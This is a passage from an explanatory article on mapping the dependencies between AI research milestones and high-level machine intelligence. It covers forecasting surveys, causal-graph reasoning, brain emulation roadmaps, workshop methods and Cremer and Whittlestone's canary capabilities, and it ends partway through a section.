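# Mapping the Dependencies Between Current AI Research and High-Level Machine Intelligence

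## What a dependency map of AI progress is

A dependency map of AI progress is a diagram of advances in artificial intelligence, with arrows from each advance to the others it makes possible or more likely. The advances, called nodes, can be machine abilities, such as planning over long periods, or inputs, such as computing power ("compute"). The arrows usually lead to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a loose name for AI that can do nearly all economically relevant cognitive work about as well as people. Since 2008, researchers have built such maps from interviews, workshops, probabilistic models and test scores. They use the maps to estimate how soon HLMI could arrive and to choose which earlier advances to watch for as signs that it is getting closer.

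The more familiar kind of forecast gives a date. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of experts whose median estimate was a 50% chance of HLMI around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers a similar question four times since 2016. The year by which respondents saw a 50% chance was 2061 in the first round and 2042 in the latest, which they answered in December 2024, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian press report.

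The forecast "HLMI by 2040" gives readers nothing to check before 2040. If HLMI hasn't arrived by 2035, they can't tell whether the forecast is on course or already hopeless. The number also doesn't help explain why someone else prefers 2060. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, similarly criticized expert surveys in general for showing how much experts disagree, but not why, or what would change their minds. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence on timelines in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, found that virtually no forecaster explained their reasoning in enough detail for a critic to identify the step they disputed. In conversation, he sometimes persuaded another forecaster on one part of the argument, but the overall estimate rarely changed. He suspected that the estimate had never depended on those parts.

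A dependency map requires a forecaster to state which developments HLMI depends on. Suppose one person thinks HLMI requires machines with a lasting, flexible memory, and another thinks larger models on cheaper chips will be enough without it. Their predicted dates may be twenty years apart or happen to match, but in both cases they disagree about a single arrow on the map, from memory to HLMI, and each can say in advance what would count against their view. Cremer and Whittlestone add that researchers already rely on unspoken maps of this kind whenever they choose one project over another, so drawing one mostly makes existing assumptions explicit.

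### How the definition of HLMI changes the map

A dependency map first needs a defined end point, because researchers use "HLMI" (high-level machine intelligence) to mean different things. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers, asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", wording that goes back to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). It told respondents to judge feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Cremer and Whittlestone use a less demanding definition, which requires an AI system, or a collection of them, to perform at the level of an average adult on the key cognitive measures that economically relevant tasks require. MTAIR (Modeling Transformative AI Risk), a probabilistic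 model of several routes to HLMI, defines it as machines that can perform almost all economically relevant information-processing tasks, or can quickly learn to.

Take one milestone, wiring a new house. Grace and colleagues' respondents expected machines to be capable of it about 17 years after the 2023 survey, later than nearly all of the 39 tasks on the list. If HLMI means every task, wiring is a necessary node, and it brings others along: dexterous robot hands, robots that can work in a half-built house, and a price below an electrician's wage. On the MTAIR definition, reading the plans and calculating the circuits stay on the map while pulling the cable drops off it. Cremer and Whittlestone's definition has no place for the manual work either. A ten-year stall in robotics could therefore postpone HLMI in Grace and colleagues' sense and leave it untouched in the other two. (Robotics may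 still return by another door. Some researchers argue that a machine must act in a real or simulated body to understand the physical world, and on that view robotics is a means to HLMI even where it is no part of the goal.)

The difference between "every" and "almost all" matters as much. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, sets the threshold at performing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. If there were 1,000 tasks, this definition would be met at the 901st and the strict one at the 1,000th. One task that is hard to automate can therefore delay the strict version by decades without affecting the looser one. Muehlhauser also concluded that by the time machines match people at the last occupation on any such list, they will probably be far better than people at most of the others.

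Readers who compare dates also need to compare definitions, which even specialists sometimes confuse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, mistakenly pairs Grace and colleagues' numbers with Müller and Bostrom's definition, under which HLMI need only "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

### What an arrow can mean

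Cremer and Whittlestone give an arrow from A to B a minimum meaning: progress on A will allow further progress on B. They leave it to each study to say more. In practice people draw the same arrow for four different claims:

- A is necessary for B. No route to B avoids A.
- A makes B more likely, though B could happen without it.
- A makes B cheaper or brings it sooner, though B would come anyway.
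- A merely came before B.

Necessity is the strongest claim and the easiest to refute, since a single case of B without A is enough. It also puts a constraint on forecasts. If A is necessary for B, then for any year *t*

P(B by *t*) ≤ P(A by *t*),

and the even-odds date for B cannot fall before the even-odds date for A. Survey answers break this rule badly. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, since jobs consist of tasks, so the automation of all jobs should come no later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues' respondents put even odds on machines doing every task by 2047 and on machines being able to do every job by 2116. In the 2024 round Portfolio gives 2042 and 2098. Grace and colleagues do not know what accounts for the gap. Among their suggestions is that people picture physical work when they read "occupations" and not when they read "tasks", which would mean that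 the respondents had two different maps in mind.

Commercial success illustrates the weaker claim that A makes B more likely. Muehlhauser reports the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that once several AI applications became good enough to sell, even small improvements were worth large sums, and companies invested accordingly. A profitable speech recogniser can therefore raise the odds that someone builds a later system, even if that system doesn't use it. The relation between algorithms and hardware is the standard example of the claim about cost. Each can make up for shortcomings in the other, so a better algorithm lowers the cost of B without being necessary for it.

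One advance can precede another without the second depending on the first. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, in 2016. AlphaGo's neural networks did not build on Deep Blue's chess knowledge, so an arrow from the first victory to the second would show only the order in which they happened.

### Common causes and the intervention test

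Both programs benefited from cheaper computing. A common cause is a factor that advances two capabilities without either depending on the other. It can make them appear in such a regular order that one seems to depend on the other. Suppose A needs 1,000 units of compute and B needs 10,000. As compute grows, A will come before B in every laboratory and every country, but B would arrive on the same day even if nobody worked on A.

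The difference has a standard notation. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did much to develop the theory of causal graphs, writes P(B | A) for the probability of B given that A has been observed, and P(B | do(A)) for the probability of B when someone intervenes to bring A about. In the example, observing A raises the probability of B because it is evidence that compute has grown, but bringing A about while compute stays the same leaves the probability of B unchanged.

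The map should therefore include an arrow from A to B only if holding A back would delay B. If it wouldn't, the arrow should be removed, even if B has consistently followed A in the past. Someone who only wants warning of B can still watch A, as one watches a barometer for signs of a storm. But a government that hopes to delay B by restricting A can succeed only if B depends on A.

Nobody can rerun the history of AI without one of its inputs, so large questions about dependence have to be tested by thought experiment. Grace and colleagues asked survey respondents how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of any one of five inputs: researcher effort, the fall in the cost of computation, work on training datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most,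 and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress the least. But the estimates for the five inputs were fairly close together, and opinions on each one ranged widely. So many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood the question. The results are best read as a record of what researchers believe about the dependencies. On a small scale, engineers can run a real test by removing one component from a system, retraining it and measuring the loss in performance, but the result may not carry over to much larger systems.

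### Working out dates with AND and OR gates

A map needs a rule for combining arrows that lead to the same step. An AND gate means the step requires all of its inputs, while an OR gate means any one of them is enough. Suppose A arrives in 2028, B arrives in 2031, and both lead to C. C can come no earlier than 2031 if it requires both, but it can come in 2028 if either is enough. Two forecasters who agree about A and B can therefore differ by three years on C, and further study of A or B will not resolve their disagreement.

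Inputs seldom turn into results at once, so the sum needs a lag, *L*, for the work between the inputs and C:

AND: earliest C = max(A, B) + *L*

OR: earliest C = min(A, B) + *L*

| Case | Earliest C if it needs both | Earliest C if either will do |
|---|---|---|
| A in 2028, B in 2031, no lag | 2031 | 2028 |
| The same, with a lag of one year | 2032 | 2029 |
| A held back to 2030, no lag | 2031 | 2030 |
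| A held back to 2038, no lag | 2038 | 2031 |

The two lower rows show why the intervention test must specify how long the delay is. When C needs both inputs, holding A back by two years does not delay C, because B still arrives later. A is necessary, but it could arrive up to three years later without delaying C. When either input is enough, holding A back by ten years delays C by only three, because B arrives in 2031. A short delay shows which input currently sets C's date, while an indefinite delay shows whether an input is necessary at all.

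Lags can also differ between routes. If C takes five years of work from A but one year from B, and the routes would deliver C in 2033 and 2032 respectively, the OR gate gives 2032, even though B arrives later than A. Large maps combine both kinds of gate because they include several alternative routes to HLMI, each with its own list of requirements. When dates are uncertain, taking the earliest or latest of several estimates introduces a bias, which MTAIR acknowledges in its own model.

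For anyone using A as a warning of C, the lead time is the interval between them. In the AND case with no lag, someone who sees A in 2028 has three years to prepare, if B really is three years off. In the OR case, they have no time. Cremer and Whittlestone concede that their method assumes some interval between milestones, and that unlocking an important capability could in some cases lead to very rapid progress on the next. They call the capabilities they would watch canaries, after the birds miners used to detect bad air. These are either capabilities that unlock many others or bottlenecks, which every known route to some important later milestone passes through. A bottleneck gives useful warning only if enough work remains after it.

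### The nodes, and where the arrows come from

The nodes on these maps are mostly capabilities, data, compute or algorithms. A capability node is most useful when observers can agree on the day it is reached. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives the good example of an AI model that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave even odds of this by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave even odds by 2028. Superforecasters are people with a strong record in forecasting contests. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest tasks that models could complete at that success rate took a human expert an hour and a half. "Common sense" is a less useful node because people could argue for decades over whether AI had reached it.

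Data and compute are quantities, so a mapmaker has to choose a threshold for each, such as a certain amount of computation for a certain price, before anyone can say when it is reached. Algorithms are the hardest to place in advance. Muehlhauser thought it easier to predict how much computation a given sum would buy in twenty years than which computing architecture would supply it, and anyone who maps a method before its invention faces the same difficulty. Some mapmakers also include funding and researchers' labour further upstream.

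Most of the arrows come from expert judgement. It is the only source that covers capabilities that do not exist yet, but agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it looks. Muehlhauser noticed that expert opinion on HLMI matched simple extrapolations of computing power, and pointed out that many of the experts had probably known those extrapolations for years. They may agree only because they have read the same forecasts.

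Other arrows come from theory. Some follow from definitions. For example, a machine that can do every task must be able to wire a house. Others follow from a model of what learning requires, such as an estimate of the computation needed to train a system as capable as a human brain. These arrows are explicit, and critics can challenge them one at a time, but they are only as reliable as their premises. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) lists forecasts from explicit models with median years ranging from 2052 to beyond 3000.

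The third source is measurement. Researchers can compare many AI systems on many tests and look for abilities that appear only where others are already present. This method uses data instead of opinion, but it only works for abilities that existing systems have to some degree. Common causes are also most misleading here, because larger and newer models tend to score higher on nearly everything.

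## Early roadmaps: brain emulation, the 2009 AGI workshop and scenario network mapping

The researchers who first mapped routes to HLMI worked mainly through workshops, so the arrows on their maps depend on the judgement of whoever attended. The most detailed early map concerns whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain closely enough to build a software model that behaves as the original would. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, published it as a roadmap after a two-day meeting at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in May 2007. The meeting brought together specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. A fully successful emulation of a person would count as HLMI, since it could do the cognitive work that the person could. (The MTAIR model later includes emulation as one of several routes.)

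Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation from a simulation. Let *x* be the state of a brain, *I* its inputs and *O* its outputs. Two rules, *f* and *g*, give the next state and the outputs:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*))

*O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A second system, with rules *F* and *G*, simulates the brain if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if *F* also matches *f*, so that the same internal steps lead to the outputs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent one, while an emulation would recall the memory or report that it was missing. Even a good emulation would drift from the original, because small errors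 grow in a chaotic system. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the emulation's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise.

Brain emulation is well suited to roadmapping because it requires comparatively little theory of intelligence. Builders need to know the brain's parts, the connections between them and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but not why the whole arrangement can think. The project therefore has a definite goal. Sandberg and Bostrom thought artificial intelligence lacked one, since nobody in 2008 had a clear measure of how far AI was from success.

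### From scan to simulation

The roadmap divides the work into three capabilities. Scanning includes preserving the brain, cutting it into thin sections and imaging them. Interpretation uses software to turn the images into a model by correcting distortions, tracing each neuron, finding the synapses (the junctions between neurons) and estimating how strong each one is. Simulation requires computers with enough memory, speed and internal bandwidth to run the model, along with a simulated body and surroundings.

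A finished emulation needs all three, so they form an AND gate. But Sandberg and Bostrom found few cases in which engineers had to finish one capability before they could start on another. Better microscopes make image processing more useful, for example, and vice versa. They concluded that the field had no obvious bottleneck and that work on many capabilities could proceed at once. The date of the first emulation still depends on whichever capability arrives last, and Sandberg and Bostrom warned that slow progress in one area could reduce funding and demand in the others.

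Sandberg and Bostrom also asked who would pay for each part of brain emulation. Computer makers were improving processors and memory for their own customers, while microscopy depended on research grants. A few tasks, such as identifying synapses automatically and handling very large numbers of tissue blocks, had hardly any sponsors outside brain emulation. They considered these the hardest to forecast because so few people worked on them. This makes any forecast date for the whole project less reliable, since one of these tasks may well be the last to be solved.

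The roadmap lists fifteen milestones. The early ones involve answering basic questions, such as how much detail a model needs and whether researchers can work out what a neuron does from a scan of its structure. The next is an automated pipeline that turns a tissue sample into a simulation with little human help. After that, the work is mostly scaling up, from a worm or insect to a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a human.

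### Levels of detail and their computing demands

Brain emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the existence of a scale below which details can be left out of the model. Emulating an old computer, for example, requires copying its stored bits but not the electrons in its circuits, because the electrons affect the result only through the bits. If events at the brain's smallest scale constantly alter events at larger ones, no simplified model will work.

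Sandberg and Bostrom describe eleven possible levels, from broad functional modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll, most workshop participants expected the required level to be between 4 and 6. Two were more hopeful about simpler models, and two thought that the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the processing speed needed to run a human brain in real time and the first year in which $1 million would buy it. The table gives four of the levels.

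| Level | What the model represents | Operations per second | Earliest year, supercomputer trend | Earliest year, ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Firing neurons and their connections | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Also voltages and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
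| 9 | Also proteins, their states and their positions in the cell | 10^30 | 2063 | 2119 |

The speeds are products of three estimates. At level 5, a brain has about 10^15 compartments (small segments of neurons). Each needs about 1,000 operations per time step, and the model takes 10,000 steps a second:

10^15 × 10^3 × 10^4 = 10^22

The dates come from price trends. Processing per dollar was growing tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers. Level 5 needs 10,000 times the speed of level 4, so it arrives about 15 or 26 years later. A budget of $1 billion is 1,000 times larger than $1 million, which brings each date forward by about 11 or 19 years. A tenfold error in the required speed moves the dates by only four to six years. The level 4 entry appears to contain such an error, since its listed factors (10^15 connections, 10 operations each, 1,000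 steps a second) multiply to 10^19.

The choice of level matters far more, moving the date on the supercomputer trend from 2019 to 2063. An early experiment that settled the level would therefore have improved the forecast more than any refinement of the hardware trends. Affordable hardware is also only one input to an AND gate, so even the right row of the table would give only the earliest possible date. Sandberg and Bostrom's rough conclusion was that human emulation should be possible before 2050 if level 5 is enough, and emulation of small mammals one or two decades earlier.

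### The brain emulation milestones in 2025

Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the field and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The table compares their findings with the main milestones of 2008.

| Milestone from 2008 | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Settle the necessary level of detail | Open |
| Simulate a whole organism, using typical data for its species | Partly reached: worm models with simulated bodies reproduce basic behaviours |
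| Deduce what neurons do from scans | Unsolved |
| Compile a complete inventory of a nervous system | Wiring complete for the worm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly, but most wiring maps lack detailed molecular data |
| Automate the pipeline from tissue to simulation | Not reached: AI traces the neurons, but people still correct the results |
| Emulate a worm or an insect | Still a goal |
| Emulate a mouse | Largest dense reconstruction is one cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons |
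| Emulate a human | Feasibility tests near human scale, with much simplified neurons |

A wiring diagram is not enough to emulate even a small nervous system. Biologists published the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, and in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate. The worm is so small that computing power was never the difficulty, but researchers still lack measurements of how each neuron and synapse behaves, and no one has recorded more than about half of its neurons at once.

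Because of this gap, Zanichelli and colleagues put recording activity in a living brain first, whereas the 2008 roadmap starts with scanning a preserved one. Recording supplies the information that a scan leaves out. It has improved about a hundredfold since 2008, measured by the number of neurons recorded and how often, but no team has simultaneously captured more than 90% of any animal's neurons at single-neuron resolution.

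In small animals, researchers may be able either to record what the neurons do or to deduce it from structure. In mammals, Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical constraints to keep recording far from complete for the foreseeable future. Mapping structure has no such limit, because researchers can take as long as they need to image preserved tissue. If Zanichelli and colleagues are right, deducing function from structure is a bottleneck for mouse or human emulation, although the 2008 roadmap identified no obvious bottlenecks. They therefore propose that researchers first learn how structure determines function in worms, fish and flies, where they can measure both, and then apply the result to larger brains.

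Sandberg and Bostrom were more accurate in judging that difficulty interpreting images was holding the field back more than a shortage of them. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron, for people to check the traced neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI methods have since cut the cost of checking to about that of imaging, at least for volumes of around a cubic millimetre.

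They also disagree with the 2008 view that computing power was one of the most likely things to delay large simulations. They estimate that a simplified mouse brain needs about 10^14 operations per second, which a single advanced chip could perform in 2025. It also needs 1–2 terabytes of memory, several times what such a chip holds. The simulation must therefore run on several chips, and the connections between them limit its speed. Scientists now think a human emulation is probably a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. The 2008 estimate was "before mid-century", so the expected date has hardly moved earlier and may have moved later.

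### The 2009 AGI workshop

In 2009, researchers held a small workshop, building on earlier meetings, to map a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a near-synonym of HLMI. Unlike researchers working on brain emulation, they had no existing object to copy. Sam Adams, Itamar Arel, Joscha Bach, Ben Goertzel and others published the results in 2012 as *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*.

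The organisers of the 2009 AGI workshop wanted a roadmap with one stage after another, to give the research community a common direction. *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) reports that they were disappointed to end up with something more like a mountain range, with many paths towards the summit and no way to tell from the bottom which was easiest. The participants also found it hard to agree because each argued for the roadmap that suited their own system. Goertzel had helped to design OpenCog and Bach had designed MicroPsi, both frameworks for building general intelligence. Gruetzemacher and Paradice observe that such a framework can itself serve as its developer's roadmap.

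Agreement was difficult because participants could favor different routes to AGI. One might have built a system around logical reasoning and plan to add vision later, while another, who began with robots, might think reasoning must grow out of perception. Each can draw a clear sequence of necessary steps, but a joint map has to connect the two sequences with an OR gate. A milestone is then necessary for AGI only if both routes include it, so the joint map may have few bottlenecks.

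The workshop's choice of subjects looked good ten years later. Gruetzemacher and Paradice count general video-game learning, reading and grade-school tasks as more than half of the roadmap, and by 2019 some of AI's most impressive advances had come in these areas. DeepMind had built systems that played Atari games and StarCraft, and OpenAI had built the language model GPT-2. Gruetzemacher and Paradice concede that the amount of real progress was debatable, but they call the roadmap a much better guide than forecasts, for which they cite a 2011 survey by Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel. *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, 2019) summarises that survey as finding that experts expected human-level AI in the coming decades, with much disagreement.

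That comparison proves little. A forecast of AGI within a few decades could not have been proven wrong by 2019. Progress in video games shows that the workshop chose a field in which progress was possible, but it does not show whether AGI depends on that progress. Faster chips and better methods for training neural networks helped cause progress in both games and reading.

### Scenario network mapping

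Gruetzemacher and Paradice concluded that an ordinary technology roadmap was unsuited to a goal with many possible routes. They proposed scenario network mapping, a workshop method from 2005, and adapted it to AGI. The method produces a lattice with two layers, one for technologies and one for milestones.

The basic unit is an event tree. Participants write a development on a large sticky note in the middle of a sheet of paper, then add smaller notes on the left for what leads to it and on the right for what it leads to. Suppose the central note is "a robot learns household tasks from video". Notes on the left might include cheap robotic hands and software that follows an object through a film, and a note on the right might be "robots work in care homes". If another group has put the same software at the centre of its own sheet, the facilitator joins the two trees with ribbon.

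A group can also break any node into smaller parts. If the group can't say what "common sense" depends on, it might divide common sense into understanding physical objects, understanding other people's intentions and so on, and map each separately. This helps with poorly understood technologies, though there is no natural point at which to stop dividing.

Gruetzemacher and Paradice recommend 15 to 20 experts, who meet for four half-day sessions over as little as two days:

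1. In about three hours, participants map the technologies behind the current state of AI and vote on its most important recent milestones.
2. In about five hours, they describe different visions of how AGI might arrive and divide into two groups. One group works forward from present technology, and the other works backward from the visions.
3. In another five hours, they connect the two sets of results, vote on what matters most, remove the rest and build new event trees for the gaps.
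4. In the last three hours, they finish the technology layer, add milestones to it and vote on those too.

Working from both ends is the most useful part of the design. People who reason only forward tend to extend their current work, while those who start from the goal and reason only backward can list requirements that nobody knows how to meet. Where the two sets of notes don't connect, the group has identified a gap it doesn't know how to bridge.

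The voting is harder to defend. Each participant marks favourites with a limited number of stickers, and the facilitator guides the group in removing unpopular milestones. This keeps the map readable but may remove an advance that only one expert foresees, even though Gruetzemacher and Paradice hope the method will reveal blind spots. The procedure also has no step for marking AND and OR gates, which a reader needs to calculate dates from the map or identify its bottlenecks.

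So far the evidence for the method is slight. Gruetzemacher and Paradice ran a single development workshop with early-career AGI researchers and used it to refine the procedure. A large majority of participants found the workshop valuable, but that doesn't show whether the map was accurate. The full exercise with leading experts was only a proposal. Cremer and Whittlestone later built their map from separate interviews instead.

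Scenario network mapping also does not produce probabilities. In *A Holistic Framework*, Gruetzemacher proposes judgmental distillation mapping for complex cases that need them. It combines qualitative scenarios with quantitative forecasts and handles 6 to 30 scenarios, compared with 30 to 50 for scenario network mapping. He says the drawbacks of judgmental distillation mapping are that it requires substantial resources and a diverse set of experts.

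Some of that effort is hard to avoid in any map with probabilities. If a development has four antecedents and each may or may not occur, there are 2^4 = 16 combinations, and a complete account needs a probability for each. With ten antecedents there are 1,024. A group that wants probabilities therefore has to leave out much of what a large wall of sticky notes can hold, or assume that the antecedents combine in some simple way.

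### Which indicators to watch

In 2020 Gruetzemacher and four colleagues asked forecasting specialists what the field should study. Their research agenda, *Forecasting AI Progress*, has the same main title as a separate 2022 report on a survey of AI researchers. They used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questions individually, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. Fifteen of the 32 people invited took part, and 12 of those 15 then scored the resulting questions from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

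In one group of questions, the experts asked which indicators were most useful. The candidates were computing power, talent, investment, economic impact and test performance. They also asked how to judge the quality of the signal from a given test, and whether forecasters should follow specific tasks or general abilities.

| Question | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| What are the most useful indicators? | 4.10 | 3.89 |
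| Which performance measures are relevant and effective? | 4.26 | 3.54 |
| How good is the signal from a given measure? | 4.20 | 3.44 |
| Should forecasters follow tasks or abilities? | 3.22 | 2.38 |
| What are the most plausible paths to transformative AI systems? | 4.20 | 2.83 |
| Average of all questions | 3.83 | 3.35 |

The experts rated searching for plausible paths and judging a signal as equally important, but they considered the search much less feasible. The two tasks are hard to separate because a rise in test scores is good evidence of progress towards HLMI only if the test measures something that lies on a path there or that advances for the same reasons. Seven to nine people scored each of these questions, so small differences mean little, but the feasibility gap between choosing indicators and mapping paths is more than a full point.

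In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), Levin and Maas asked how anyone could tell that AGI was one very large project away, as the atomic bomb was by 1942. They call the period after that threshold a runway. During it, a government could shorten a decade or more of work to a few years by spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. Each of those took about 0.4% of American GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $80 billion a year in 2020.

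Whether money can save time in this way depends on how easily people can divide the problem into parts and work on them at the same time, which Levin and Maas call the problem's surface area. Suppose three sub-problems need four, three and two years. The project takes four years if teams can solve all three at once, but nine if each depends on the one before, however many people join. In 1932 no amount of money would have produced an atomic bomb by 1935, because physicists had not yet identified the separate problems that engineers would later solve in parallel.

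Levin and Maas considered it most likely that AI was still short of the runway in 2020. They allowed that it might already be there, if larger versions of existing systems were enough, or that no runway would ever appear because one cheap discovery would complete the work. They proposed six kinds of evidence:

- Researchers can list sub-problems that would together produce AGI if solved.
- They can estimate how much performance improves with more computing power, data or training time.
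- Progress depends more on equipment that money can buy than on rare insights.
- Several approaches to each likely obstacle can proceed in parallel.
- Experiments give results quickly.
- Companies and governments change their behaviour, for example by seeking far larger budgets or making AI research more secretive.

The first item on this list is in effect a good dependency map, which the 2009 workshop had failed to produce. The next four describe how fast a project could work through such a map. Only the last can be observed without a map, and Levin and Maas relied on it for their judgement about 2020. No AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, although five technology companies each spent over $10 billion a year on research and development. Levin and Maas reasoned that these companies would have invested far more if anyone had made a convincing case that AGI was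 close.

An absence of spending is better evidence than a surge in it, because a company may multiply its AI budget when its products sell well, without believing that AGI is near. Governments can also be mistaken about what AGI requires. Levin and Maas give the example of the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the American defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993, pursuing something like AGI with only a primitive idea of what it would require. Even when a surge in spending shows what the spenders believe, outsiders still need some account of the remaining sub-problems to judge whether they are right.

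## Cremer and Whittlestone's map of 34 missing capabilities

Levin and Maas thought that one sign of approaching AGI would be a list of sub-problems whose solutions would add up to it. In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk proposed a procedure for compiling such a list, drawing arrows between its items and choosing a few to watch. They tried the procedure on HLMI, using interviews with 25 experts, and published a revised version in 2021 as *Artificial Canaries*.

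Cremer and Whittlestone took the word "canary" from the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who used it in *MIT Technology Review* earlier in 2020 to mean a sign that superintelligent AI is close. He proposed four: a program that formulates its own learning problems, a car that drives as well as a person, an AI doctor that can do the whole job, and a program that can hold a substantial conversation on a rich topic. He rejected victories at games such as Go and poker because people had done most of the work of framing the problem. *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence is about…*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the article and criticizes Etzioni for, among other things, choosing his canaries by intuition. Cremer and Whittlestone accepted his idea and looked for a systematic way to choose canaries.

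### The three steps

The procedure starts from an event that someone wants to be warned about. It could be HLMI, the automation of half of all jobs or a narrower harm. Three steps follow:

1. Experts name milestones that lie between present AI and the event.
2. The experts draw a causal graph of how the milestones depend on one another.
3. They pick out the milestones that matter most to the others. These are the canaries.

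For the second step, Cremer and Whittlestone suggest a workshop in which experts get brief training and split into groups that mix disciplines as much as possible. Each group draws its own graph. The organisers start the joint map with what the graphs have in common, and the participants discuss the remaining arrows and vote if they can't agree.

In 2020 the third step's only rule was to choose the milestones with the most outgoing arrows. Cremer and Whittlestone added bottlenecks in 2021. A bottleneck may have only one outgoing arrow, so the earlier rule could miss it even if HLMI were impossible without it. Neither version sets a numerical threshold, so the experts and organisers decide how many arrows are enough.

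The procedure assumes that some advances unlock many others. Cremer and Whittlestone give two examples. In human evolution, a musical form of communication may have made grammar possible. In AI, they argue, training networks with many layers laid the foundation for unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, speech recognition and translation. Both examples were chosen with hindsight. The second is also a training method, whereas nearly everything on their map is a capability, so a similar map drawn in 2005 might not have included it.

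### Why the experts answered questions about limits

Machine learning researchers know where present methods fail because they work around the failures every day, but none of them has built HLMI, and their training doesn't prepare them to name the milestones on the way to it. Cremer and Whittlestone therefore recommend asking them what their methods can't do, and asking psychologists which human abilities they find missing in machines. The organisers then turn each limitation into a milestone. For example, if an expert says that neural networks can't keep learning as new data comes in, the milestone is the ability to keep learning.

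The same reasoning applies to choosing whom to interview. In a second example, Cremer and Whittlestone imagine looking for early signs of AI that could manipulate voters on a large scale. They would first interview people who run online influence campaigns, who know what limits their work. These campaigners might say that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. Another group, including language-processing researchers and developmental linguists, would then map the advances that would make bots more convincing. One canary might be better sentiment analysis, software that detects the feelings expressed in a text.

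A limit of today's methods is a milestone toward HLMI only if HLMI requires overcoming it, and some items from the interviews may not meet that condition. One is conscious perception, the ability to experience the world from a first-person perspective. A machine might be able to do all economically relevant cognitive work without it. Another is interpretability, which is people's ability to understand what happens inside a network rather than an ability of the machine. The list also can't include obstacles that researchers will discover only after overcoming earlier ones.

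### The 25 interviews

Cremer conducted the interviews in 2019 and early 2020, before OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. Nine of the experts worked in machine learning, and five were other computer scientists who specialised in AI. There were three philosophers of mind and AI, two mathematicians and two cognitive psychologists. The other four came from animal cognition, neuroscience, neuro-informatics and engineering. The experts were at various stages of their careers, some in universities and some in companies.

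Each conversation followed a few set questions and otherwise ranged freely. Cremer asked, for example, what deep learning would never be able to do and whether the expert saw limits that others seemed not to notice. (Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, the method behind nearly all recent AI.) The interviews yielded 34 missing capabilities, including these:

| Missing capability | Meaning |
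|---|---|
| Grammar | Building and analysing sentences according to the rules |
| Object permanence | Representing things as still there when they are out of sight |
| Causal reasoning | Finding causal relations in data and generalising from them |
| Efficient learning | Learning from a small amount of data |
| Continual learning | Continuing to learn as new data arrives |
| Flexible memory | Storing knowledge so that it can be found and used in new tasks |
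| Navigating brittle environments | Acting in complex, irregular surroundings where rewards are unclear and slow to come |
| Metric identification | Finding a measure of success that leads a system to do the task as intended |

The items differ widely in difficulty, and AI systems have since acquired some of them, most obviously grammar. Cremer and Whittlestone included every limitation that any expert named, so the list doesn't show how many of the 25 experts would have endorsed a given item. They also kept each expert's own terms, and they acknowledge that some items may be the same problem under two names. For example, applying what was learned in one field to another is close to reasoning by analogy. Cremer's separate paper on the same interviews divides the material differently and lists 40 limitations.

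### Why the experts disagreed

In that paper Cremer looked for issues that optimists and pessimists about deep learning both mentioned, but in support of opposite conclusions. There were five:

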